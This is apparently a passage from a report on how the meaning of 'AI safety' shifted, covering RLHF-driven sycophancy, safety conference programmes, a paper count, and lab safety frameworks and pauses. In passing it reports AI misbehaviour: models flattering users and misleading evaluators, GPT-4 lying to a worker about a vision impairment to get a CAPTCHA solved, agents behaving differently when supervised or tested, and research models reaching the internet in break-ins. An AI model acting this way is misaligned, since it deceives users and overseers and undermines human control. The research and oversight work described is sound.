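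Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. The safety tests that could block a release checked mostly for misuse, meaning direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user ratings are good.

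Training can greatly amplify a mild preference for agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is now the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point above correction. With β = 1, the share of agreeing answers rises to (0.2 × 2.72) / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8), or about 40%. With β = 2, it rises to about 65%.

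To measure how often agreement scores higher, they took many prompts that contained a false belief and had public reward models score 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. For the rest, the correcting answers scored higher, and selecting more strongly for high scores made answers less sycophantic. Human feedback therefore doesn't always teach sycophancy, but it does so often enough to matter.

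Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote a prompt rates the answer, since someone with a false belief tends to like answers that agree with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, whereas InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated answers to other people's prompts. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture but cannot confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

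Human feedback is not the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 fairly small open models from five families, each at a known stage of training. A claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", swayed even models that had received no feedback. A professor's claim swayed them more than an unreliable person's, which is reasonable, because an expert's opinion is evidence.

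The pattern was different when users objected to an answer in conversation. If the user gave no reason or alternative, the untuned models largely kept their answers, but every model with later training dropped correct answers more often. If the user named another answer, most of the models with later training gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, so they were complying rather than weighing evidence. But later training also includes imitating sample answers, so training on people's comparisons may not be the only cause.

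The harm to users is already measurable. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Afterward, those who talked to a sycophantic version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends than those who talked to a franker one. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than the other group rated the franker ones, so a company that trains on such ratings will get more sycophantic models.

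*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a mental health review, takes this experiment as evidence that sycophancy is a danger to users' mental and social wellbeing rather than a technical alignment problem. It seems to be both, since it harms people's judgement and relationships and is partly caused by a reward that favours agreement over truth. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF's social limits, likewise describes sycophancy as a possible result of taking helpfulness to an extreme.

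### Work that people cannot check

A labeller who prefers a flattering answer to a quiz question could look up the right one, but checking a long program or an argument about an unfamiliar text is much harder. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect learned reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. These models were right more often, but people's approval of them rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, their explanations were unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

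This part of the problem most concerns people who expect very capable systems, and RLHF's success with chatbots does little to solve it. People could judge the backflip at a glance, but as the work becomes harder to judge, they give wrong answers that look right the same reward as correct ones.

Still, much of the research carries over. Shapira and colleagues' mathematics applies to any trait that a reward model favours, so it would also describe how a small preference for standard English leads to a chatbot that rarely uses anything else. In both cases, training amplifies a bias in the data, and the first step is to find which answers the reward model overrates.

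Researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with future risks judge this method by different standards. Suppose a company recruited labellers from every community that uses its chatbot. Its reward model would probably misclassify dialect as rudeness less often, which would be progress for a researcher studying whether the chatbot serves African American users as well as white ones. But the new labellers would be no better at finding a hidden error in a long program. A researcher worried about superhuman systems needs feedback that stays accurate as the work gets harder, and would gladly replace people's opinions with an automatic test. Researchers can't use such a test to decide whose way of speaking a chatbot should treat as normal, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to align a system to everyone's preferences at once.

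Even a technical remedy for sycophancy has this difficulty. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a user's false belief. In the example above, a penalty of one point would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep the share of agreeing answers at 20%. But someone first has to decide which beliefs are false. That is easy for a quiz question, but Cheng and colleagues had to rely on a vote among Reddit users to decide who was wrong in a personal quarrel.

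## What conference programmes show, 2016 to 2026

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences, whose organisers first issue a call for papers listing the topics they want. These calls help to date the change in what "AI safety" meant, because organisers wrote them to recruit speakers, not to argue about the history of the term. However, the topics organisers requested can differ widely from the work researchers were doing, which is recorded in the accepted papers.

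### Workshops from 2016 to 2022

Jacob Steinhardt issued a call for papers (*CfP*, 2016) for a workshop on "reliable machine learning in the wild" at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. He asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked well in the past would handle new or hostile inputs, and gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. He divided the subject into robustness, adaptation to changed surroundings, and monitoring by people. Two months after the call, he and his co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

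Nearly all of this concerns competence failures. The call doesn't mention superintelligence or even use the word "safety". But Steinhardt hoped for systems that would be "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoes the title of the 2015 research priorities, and two of the six organisers worked at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky had founded.

The organisers held a second edition later that year at NIPS (now NeurIPS). NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* describes the aim as "reliability engineering", though it also raises the prospect of autonomous systems operating at a scale too large for people to monitor. One of the sponsors was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's own *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* page describes the same workshop as "29 cutting-edge papers in AI safety" and says that such events "embed safety in the wider field".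 This partly supports Krueger's memory that people worried about extinction presented their subject in ordinary engineering terms, although the centre was quite open about it. According to ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, a 2017 edition kept robustness and adaptation and added "awareness", such as recognising that conditions have changed.

By 2019 the list also included wrong objectives. The abstract for *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference, describes current algorithms as "brittle and opaque", biased, and often trained on objectives that conflict with what people want. The organisers expected many of these problems to get worse as systems advanced, for example because a better system would find cleverer ways to exploit a badly specified objective.

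One of the organisers was Viktoriya Krakovna. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, explains that a main goal was to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety. The programme had three headings:

| Heading | Meaning | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defining the purpose of the system | Reward hacking, side effects, preference learning, fairness |
| Robustness | Designing the system to withstand perturbations | Adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness, safe exploration |
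| Assurance | Monitoring and controlling the system | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

Fairness and privacy, which Amodei and colleagues had left to others, now appeared alongside reward hacking, as did interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Krueger gave a talk on systems that make their own task easier. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake her early, when the answer is easier to guess. Making the robot better at prediction would not fix this, because its predictions are already accurate when it wakes her.

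The accepted papers were less balanced than the programme. Fourteen of the 35 were about adversarial examples, but only five were about long-term safety, two about fairness and one about privacy. The panellists found connections between the two kinds of work. For instance, a system that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for its reward function. But they warned that a solution to a near-term problem might not be general enough to help with a long-term one.

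In the same year, the AAAI, the AI association that had printed the 2015 open letter, hosted a different kind of workshop, called SafeAI. It brought in safety engineering, with topics such as certification, legal liability and experience from factories and vehicles. The organisers included a researcher from the weapons and aircraft maker Lockheed Martin. They also invited papers on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human-like abilities, and their list of topics included all of the five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" except safe exploration. The series changed little, and in 2022 SafeAI still introduced its subject with the idea that safety should be a design principle and not an option.

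Other organisers at NeurIPS that year were much more direct about the dangers. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* announced what they believed was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to "emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks", or existential risks. They offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk. The second prize suggests that researchers rarely made the connection without encouragement.

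Their four areas were robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which included using machine learning for cyberdefence. Misuse was now included too, because *ML Safety Newsletter 5* defines monitoring partly as detecting malicious use. Fairness and privacy, which had both been on the ICLR list three years earlier, were not among the four areas.

### From reliability to alignment at AAAI

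The older meaning was still in use a few months later. For its February 2023 conference, AAAI created a special track, a category of papers with its own reviewing criteria. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* states that many AI algorithms "fail to guarantee safety and success". The topics include safe control, uncertainty, distribution shift and mathematical verification, but not alignment or misuse. The organisers warned of "catastrophic failures", but in context they meant the breakdown of an unreliable system, not a threat to humanity.

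For 2024 the association added "Responsible" to the track's name. According to a copy of the call published by CeRAI, a responsible-AI centre in India, the organisers kept most of the earlier text but added that generative AI brought new problems, such as invented facts, leaked information and toxic language.

The 2025 track started from the opposite premise. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* explains that the track exists because people are building "more and more capable AI systems", whose goals and actions need to match human values. It lists eight topics: value alignment, scalable oversight and control, robustness and security, interpretability, governance, superintelligence, evaluation, and participation. Two of the five chairs worked at Anthropic.

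The alignment track seems to have replaced the reliability one. In the 2025 call, the rule limiting how many papers one person could submit still used the initials of Safe, Robust and Responsible AI. The 2026 call (AAAI, 2025) replaced them with the initials of AI Alignment and kept the same eight topics. The AAAI proceedings for 2025 mention only two special tracks, on alignment and on social impact. Researchers working on verification or uncertainty could still submit to the main conference, but they no longer had their own track with safety in its name.

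In July 2026 the association published its call for the February 2027 conference. AAAI (2026) replaced the topic of superintelligence with recursive self-improvement and automated AI research, and asked for work on how people would recognise that their oversight of such systems was failing. Other additions reflect recent trouble with agents. They include *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, and the question of what a test still measures once a system recognises that it is being tested. This last problem had made the results of the 2026 intrusion replays hard to interpret.

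But the organisers also added sycophancy, emotional reliance on chatbots, and effects on jobs and institutions. They kept participation, the question of how affected communities can shape a system's values. The list grew to include both more capable systems and more of the ordinary harms of systems already in use.

Calls from the whole decade also reflect the shift in the meaning of robustness, from working reliably towards resisting misuse.

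| Call | Robustness |
|---|---|
| ICML workshop, 2016 | Coping with new or possibly hostile inputs |
| ICLR workshop, 2019 | Withstanding perturbations |
| AAAI safety track, 2023 | Withstanding disturbances, failures and new circumstances |
| AAAI alignment track, 2025 | Working well in new or hostile environments, including when someone attempts misuse |
| AAAI alignment track, 2027 | Keeping alignment or safety properties in new or hostile environments |

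### Conferences for both safety and ethics

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has tried to keep the two subjects together. It held its first conference in February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), an attendee's account, describes a strong emphasis on government action and a ten-point call to policymakers, researchers and industry.

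The papers from the 2026 conference, which IASEAI published in July, cover a wide range of subjects. One is about predicting foot complications in diabetic patients. Others deal with bias in text and images, rare situations in automated driving, and chatbots' answers to people with psychosis. Krakovna co-wrote one that tests whether advanced models can act stealthily, and another proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The same volume includes Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's study of how rarely safety and ethics researchers write papers together, which suggests that the two groups are not yet one community, although they share a conference.

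The older AI ethics conferences have also responded to the spread of AI. AlgoSoc's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* includes the call for the October 2026 meeting of AIES, in which the organisers wrote that AI systems were "no longer experimental artifacts" but part of the infrastructure that shapes government, work and knowledge. They were concerned with how widely people already used AI systems, whereas AAAI's alignment track responded to what the systems had become able to do.

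### Counting 69,290 papers

Calls for papers do not show how much of each kind of work researchers produced. In November 2026, Mírian Silva, of the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Serena Oduro, of the Data & Society Research Institute, published *Whose Safety?*, a count of conference papers. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences had accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language technology, and three cover ethics and society. The three ethics and society conferences published only 2.5% of the papers.

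A language model first assigned each paper to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because a paper wrongly left out at this stage would be lost. A related model then reread the 8,374 papers in those two classes and removed any in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

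Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Their fastest growth came after the arrival of ChatGPT. Ethics papers grew roughly in line with the conferences, from 318 to 1,213, and safety papers outnumbered them by 2025.

The subjects of safety papers also changed between 2020 and 2025. Research on how models work fell from 56% of papers to 33%, while research that attacks, defends, tests or constrains models rose from 18% to 60%. Mathematical theory about idealised agents, a speciality of MIRI, fell from 18% to under 1%.

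Silva and Oduro also recorded what kind of evidence each abstract described. A paper could use several kinds.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

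Most ethics papers also rely on automated metrics, but they are about nine times as likely to use data from participants and twelve times as likely to report an audit. The difference matters for harms that appear only when people use a system. A benchmark can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users, but Cheng and colleagues needed human participants to study how the flattery affected them.

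### How far the figures hold

The collection itself looks sound. The programme of AIES (2025), for example, gives 238 accepted papers, exactly the number in the study.

Percentages for 2020 are much less reliable, because they are based on only 34 papers. Research on understanding models made up 56% of them, or 19 papers, and reclassifying three of those would change the figure by nine points. Still, 14 of the 34 papers would have to change category for the share for attack, defence and constraint to reach its 2025 level, so that rise is real even if its size is uncertain. Papers on understanding models increased from 19 to about 417, and papers on the theory of idealised agents from six to about eight, but their shares fell because other subjects grew faster.

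"Attack, defence and constraint" is also a broad category. About a third of its papers over the six years concern alignment training methods such as RLHF, so a paper on making a chatbot more helpful and honest could count towards the 60%.

The definition of safety affects the results more than the small numbers do. Silva and Oduro defined it as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They classed the robustness of narrower systems as reliability, so an attack on an image classifier counts as reliability while a similar attack on a chatbot counts as safety. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would be counted as having moved into safety, even if their methods, and perhaps their motives, had stayed the same.

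Silva and Oduro chose this definition because leading AI companies use it to decide which dangers require action. Because they started from the new meaning of "AI safety" and counted how much work fits it, their study cannot show that the meaning changed. The organisers of the 2019 ICLR workshop considered its 14 papers on adversarial examples safety research, but Silva and Oduro's definition would probably have put many of them in the reliability class.

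Which papers count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. Roytburg and Miller used a broader one than Silva and Oduro, whose collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Silva and Oduro classified only 27% of these as safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics.

The crossover in 2025 is less certain than the growth. Safety led by only 69 papers, and deciding which papers to keep was the study's least reliable step. When Silva and Oduro repeated this step on a sample with a model from another developer, the two models agreed on 85% of papers. Since most papers are kept, the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. One of the researchers reviewed 34 of the disagreements and agreed with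 the original model on 29, which is reassuring, though she was checking her own study. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, safety led 1,255 papers to 836, and an error large enough to reverse that lead is much less likely.

Only 28 of the study's 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrusted AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks, even though safety researchers talk about these dangers most. Silva and Oduro found this surprising because researchers justify the field by the threat of catastrophe.

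This is partly because each paper could have only one main subject, so a method for finding signs of deception inside a model might count as interpretability. The study also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much of this research appears. Anthropic and AISI, for example, published their investigations of the 2026 intrusions on their own websites. The 28 papers are therefore a poor measure of how much work exists on catastrophic risk, but a student who learned about AI safety only from these conferences would read mostly about interpreting chatbots, attacking them and training them to behave.

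### Whose harm counts

Silva and Oduro made their count to test an argument about racism. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican philosopher, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white, well-off man as if he stood for all humanity. She argued that it defined Black and Indigenous people as less than human, and so justified slavery and colonialism. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety has inherited this view. They say researchers call a harm catastrophic if it would reach that man, but call it bias if it falls on Black people. Anti-Black racism has already had catastrophic effects, so they see no good reason for a field that aims to prevent catastrophe to exclude it.

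They stated in advance what they expected to find and which results would prove them wrong. If racial harm had become a safety topic, for example, research on it should have increased alongside safety research at the mainstream conferences. Instead, 139 of the 254 papers that focused on race appeared at the three small ethics conferences, and only 30 at the four machine-learning ones. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as a detail of a dataset, and none named Black communities. Three of the 254 papers on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

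Some of this follows from the classification. The models had instructions to class studies of social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated the bias mainly as a safety problem in advanced systems. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they recorded each paper's vocabulary separately from its class. But "bias" and "fairness", the usual words for racial harm, both count as ethics vocabulary. The result shows that the two fields describe harm differently, but not whether the cause is the prejudice Wynter described or a division of labour between specialists.

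Silva and Oduro's finding that only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, needs a similar qualification. They did not count an abstract as mentioning harm to people if it mentioned only catastrophic risk, even though a catastrophe would harm people. They also conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They may be right, but they did not measure severity.

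Their case is strongest where safety measures themselves cause harm. Several papers in the collection found that toxicity filters, detoxification or alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, as Xu and colleagues had found with GPT-2. The researchers framed and published these findings as ethics. Race was not a major topic in any of the 91 safety papers that evaluated harmful or untrustworthy outputs, although that category explicitly includes unfair ones. A developer who read only the safety papers could therefore build a filter that blocks ordinary speech without knowing about this problem.

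Silva and Oduro do not treat AI ethics as a model. Under 2% of ethics papers named Black communities, and more than half of the papers on race referred only to "racial or ethnic minorities". They also warn against bringing research on race into AI safety without changing the safety field's approach. Adding African American English to an automated benchmark would make the dialect more visible in safety research, but it would not require anyone to ask its speakers what harm the system had done them.

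## What laboratories' own documents call safety

Silva and Oduro excluded company reports from their count but took their definition of AI safety from the companies that write those reports. The reports matter because a developer that names a danger in one may later have to delay a product over it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published several, far enough apart in time to compare.

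### DeepMind in 2018 and 2025

In September 2018 DeepMind started a blog about its safety research with Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini's *Building safe artificial intelligence*. They described the work as "designing systems that reliably function as intended" and divided it into specification, robustness and assurance. Krakovna and her co-organisers used the same headings for their ICLR workshop the following year.

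The speeding delivery robot has a problem of specification. Ortega and Maini illustrated a lack of robustness with a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet, meets one in an office and washes it with soap. Assurance covered monitoring and control.

DeepMind researchers had already turned part of this division into an experiment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) described eight kinds of safety problem in small grid worlds, where an agent moves around and collects a reward R. Each world also had a performance function R*, which measured what the designers wanted and was hidden from the agent. If R = R*, the agent has the right goal and can fail only by handling its surroundings badly, so the problem is robustness. If R ≠ R*, the agent can earn a high reward and still do the wrong thing, so the problem is specification. In one specification problem, the agent was penalised for taking a shortcut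 only when a supervisor was present, although the designers never wanted it to take the shortcut.

Attackers appeared under robustness, as people who tamper with a system's inputs. Neither document had a heading for customers who use a working system to do harm.

By 2025 misuse was one of DeepMind's two main concerns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) considered systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and said it was plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030. It covered only severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", and grouped the risks by the kind of defence each needs.

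| Risk | Meaning | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system do harm against the developer's wishes | Helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure | Main subject |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm the developer did not intend | Giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Main subject |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without knowing it | Overloading a power line that needs maintenance | Set aside |
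| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and systems cause harm together, with no single one at fault | AI gradually taking over political and economic decisions | Set aside |

Much of the work from 2018 continued under these new headings. Badly specified goals became a source of misalignment, and hostile inputs, now called jailbreaks, came under misuse. The soap-wielding robot would belong mainly under mistakes. Monitoring continued, but as a safeguard in case training had failed to align a model. Shah and colleagues wanted developers to treat the model as an untrusted insider, much as a bank guards against a dishonest employee.

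Shah and colleagues gave several reasons for setting mistakes aside. Nobody is trying to make a mistake worse, so ordinary testing and safety engineering, which already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, should work about as well on an AI's mistakes. Where attackers are a threat, defences that can stop an attacker should also stop a mistake. Mistakes also come from a lack of ability or information, and many people are already working to make AI more capable. Shah and colleagues thought severe harm from a mistake was most plausible in military uses, where competition might push people to deploy AI despite the danger, and in research, where an AI might invent something without understanding how dangerous it was.

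This is a reasonable argument about harm to humanity as a whole, and neither the Uber crash nor the 2026 intrusions came close to that scale. But it depends on organisations taking the ordinary precautions. Shah and colleagues recommended, among other precautions, testing a system in settings with gradually higher stakes, and they gave self-driving cars as the example. Uber had no formal safety plan when it tested its car in Tempe.

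Shah and colleagues also defined "knowing" very broadly. A system knows something, in their sense, if that thing could in principle be predicted from what is inside the system or its training. If an AI jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke counts as a mistake, because the reason it hurts lies outside the system. But a lending program that rejects minority applicants more often is misaligned, because part of it changes the evaluation according to the applicant's group.

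Loan discrimination, a standard subject of AI ethics, is therefore the first example of misalignment in DeepMind's plan. The definition may be too broad. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's movements for a reason that was also internal to the system, and Uber would hardly have endorsed the result, yet the failure looks like a lack of ability. Although the plan calls the lending program misaligned, the program falls outside the plan's main purpose, because rejecting loans unfairly is not severe harm as Shah and colleagues defined it.

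### OpenAI from GPT-2 to the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse or spam. In the same announcement, it noted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI was therefore already worried about misuse when the model was still obviously unreliable.

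OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 over nine months, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, while it and outside researchers looked for harm. In a survey by Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the largest version's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the second-smallest. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the largest version. It also said that researchers needed standards for studying bias in language models. All of these decisions were about release, and nobody at OpenAI suggested that training GPT-2 had been dangerous.

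The system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, discussed twelve areas of risk, including invented facts, biased outputs, privacy, weapons, cyberattacks, lost jobs and overreliance on the model. More than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI test it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself, and found early versions ineffective at both. During these tests, the model persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

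OpenAI treated discrimination and self-replication as risks of the same model in the same document. It did not set a level of either risk that would require it to hold the model back.

OpenAI introduced thresholds in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a set of published rules linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI said the planned framework would "complement and extend" its existing work on risk. The first version followed in December. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories, and could release it only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. If any rating remained critical, OpenAI could not develop the model further.

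OpenAI revised the categories in April 2025. It tracks a category by testing models against thresholds, while a research category has no thresholds yet.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |
| Acting autonomously | Tracked | Research |
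| AI that improves AI | Part of autonomy | Tracked |
| Deliberately underperforming in tests, or undermining safeguards | Not a category | Research |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 kept only two levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

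OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm was either sudden or impossible to undo. It used "severe" to mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Discrimination fits this test badly even when it affects millions of people, because it is neither new nor sudden, and it harms people separately, through individual decisions such as rejected applications.

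Persuasion fitted badly too. OpenAI dropped it from its list of catastrophic risks and dealt with it by restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. Other organisations disagreed about where it belonged, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. In May 2026, a year after dropping persuasion, OpenAI took up a similar subject in a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and applies mostly to models that outsiders can already use.

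### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In their 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues cited early evidence that existing models did not meaningfully increase a bad actor's ability to do severe harm. About seventeen months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release.

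The thresholds were supposed to warn OpenAI of this kind of danger, and for cyberattacks they seem to have done so. Misalignment was harder to fit into the framework. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning and said it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were theoretical. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment."

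OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time the trigger was an event inside the laboratory rather than a test score showing what a customer might do with the model.

During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI thought developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Safety engineers have raised other objections.

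The new rules appeared on 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers three stages in the life of a model.

During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Before employees can use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment, and it then watches the model's behaviour closely. The measures for public release address both misuse and misalignment. A model needs a review before moving to the next stage.

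OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system for stopping research models. The system halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is designed to keep working when other systems fail and to stop the models if it fails itself.

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still described its framework as a guide to the safe deployment of its models. With GPT-2, the company could keep the public safe by not publishing a file. OpenAI's account of safety now puts containment before release, because the 2026 rules assume that a model may do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

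On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Bostrom wrote about a similar worry in 2014, but Altman and Brockman lead a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

### Anthropic's safety policies

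The dangers described in Anthropic's documents changed less, because the company had very capable systems in mind from the start. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained that Anthropic's founders thought AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and weren't confident that it would go well. Anthropic compared people supervising such systems to a novice trying to spot a chess grandmaster's bad moves.

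It described three possibilities for how hard alignment might be. If alignment turned out to be easy, the main dangers would be larger versions of existing ones, such as toxic outputs and misuse. If it was difficult, a lot of research might still prevent a catastrophe. If it was impossible, Anthropic's job would be to prove this and raise the alarm. Shah and colleagues cited the same range of difficulty two years later, which suggests that neither company's research had yet settled how hard alignment is.

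In September 2023 Anthropic turned part of this view into rules called the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AGORA's summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, models that could carry out AI research on their own or help people make weapons of mass destruction would need stronger safeguards than existing ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The evaluation organisation METR found similar conditions for stopping in other developers' policies and included them in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

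In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) still called the policy a "voluntary framework" for reducing catastrophic risks, and said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires a published plan for improving safety and regular reports on risk, and sets rules for outside review. It puts recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section and covers commitments related to competitors in an appendix.

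Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and six months later, in August, OpenAI paused without having made quite the same promise. Anthropic told Axios at the time that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. That reassurance looks premature, since in September Anthropic acknowledged misalignment in break-ins by its own models.

### System cards in 2023 and 2026

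System cards report the tests a company ran, whereas policies describe what it intends to test. There is a large change in emphasis between OpenAI's GPT-4 card of March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, though some of the differences may reflect house style because the cards come from different companies.

| Subject | GPT-4, 2023 | Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | One of twelve risks, shown mainly through examples | Scored tests of political even-handedness and social stereotypes |
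| Refusals | The main safeguard, with figures for how often training prevented forbidden answers | Rates of refusing both harmful and harmless requests, in several languages |
| Dangerous capabilities | Short sections on weapons and cyberattacks, based largely on experts' impressions | Many tests, which determine the safeguards Anthropic must use |
| Alignment | A short section on power-seeking and similar behaviour | A long assessment of deception, sabotage, reward hacking and awareness of being tested |

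The later card measures bias more carefully than the early one does. But coverage of dangerous capabilities and alignment grew much more, and only the tests of dangerous capabilities led to a formal decision about safeguards.

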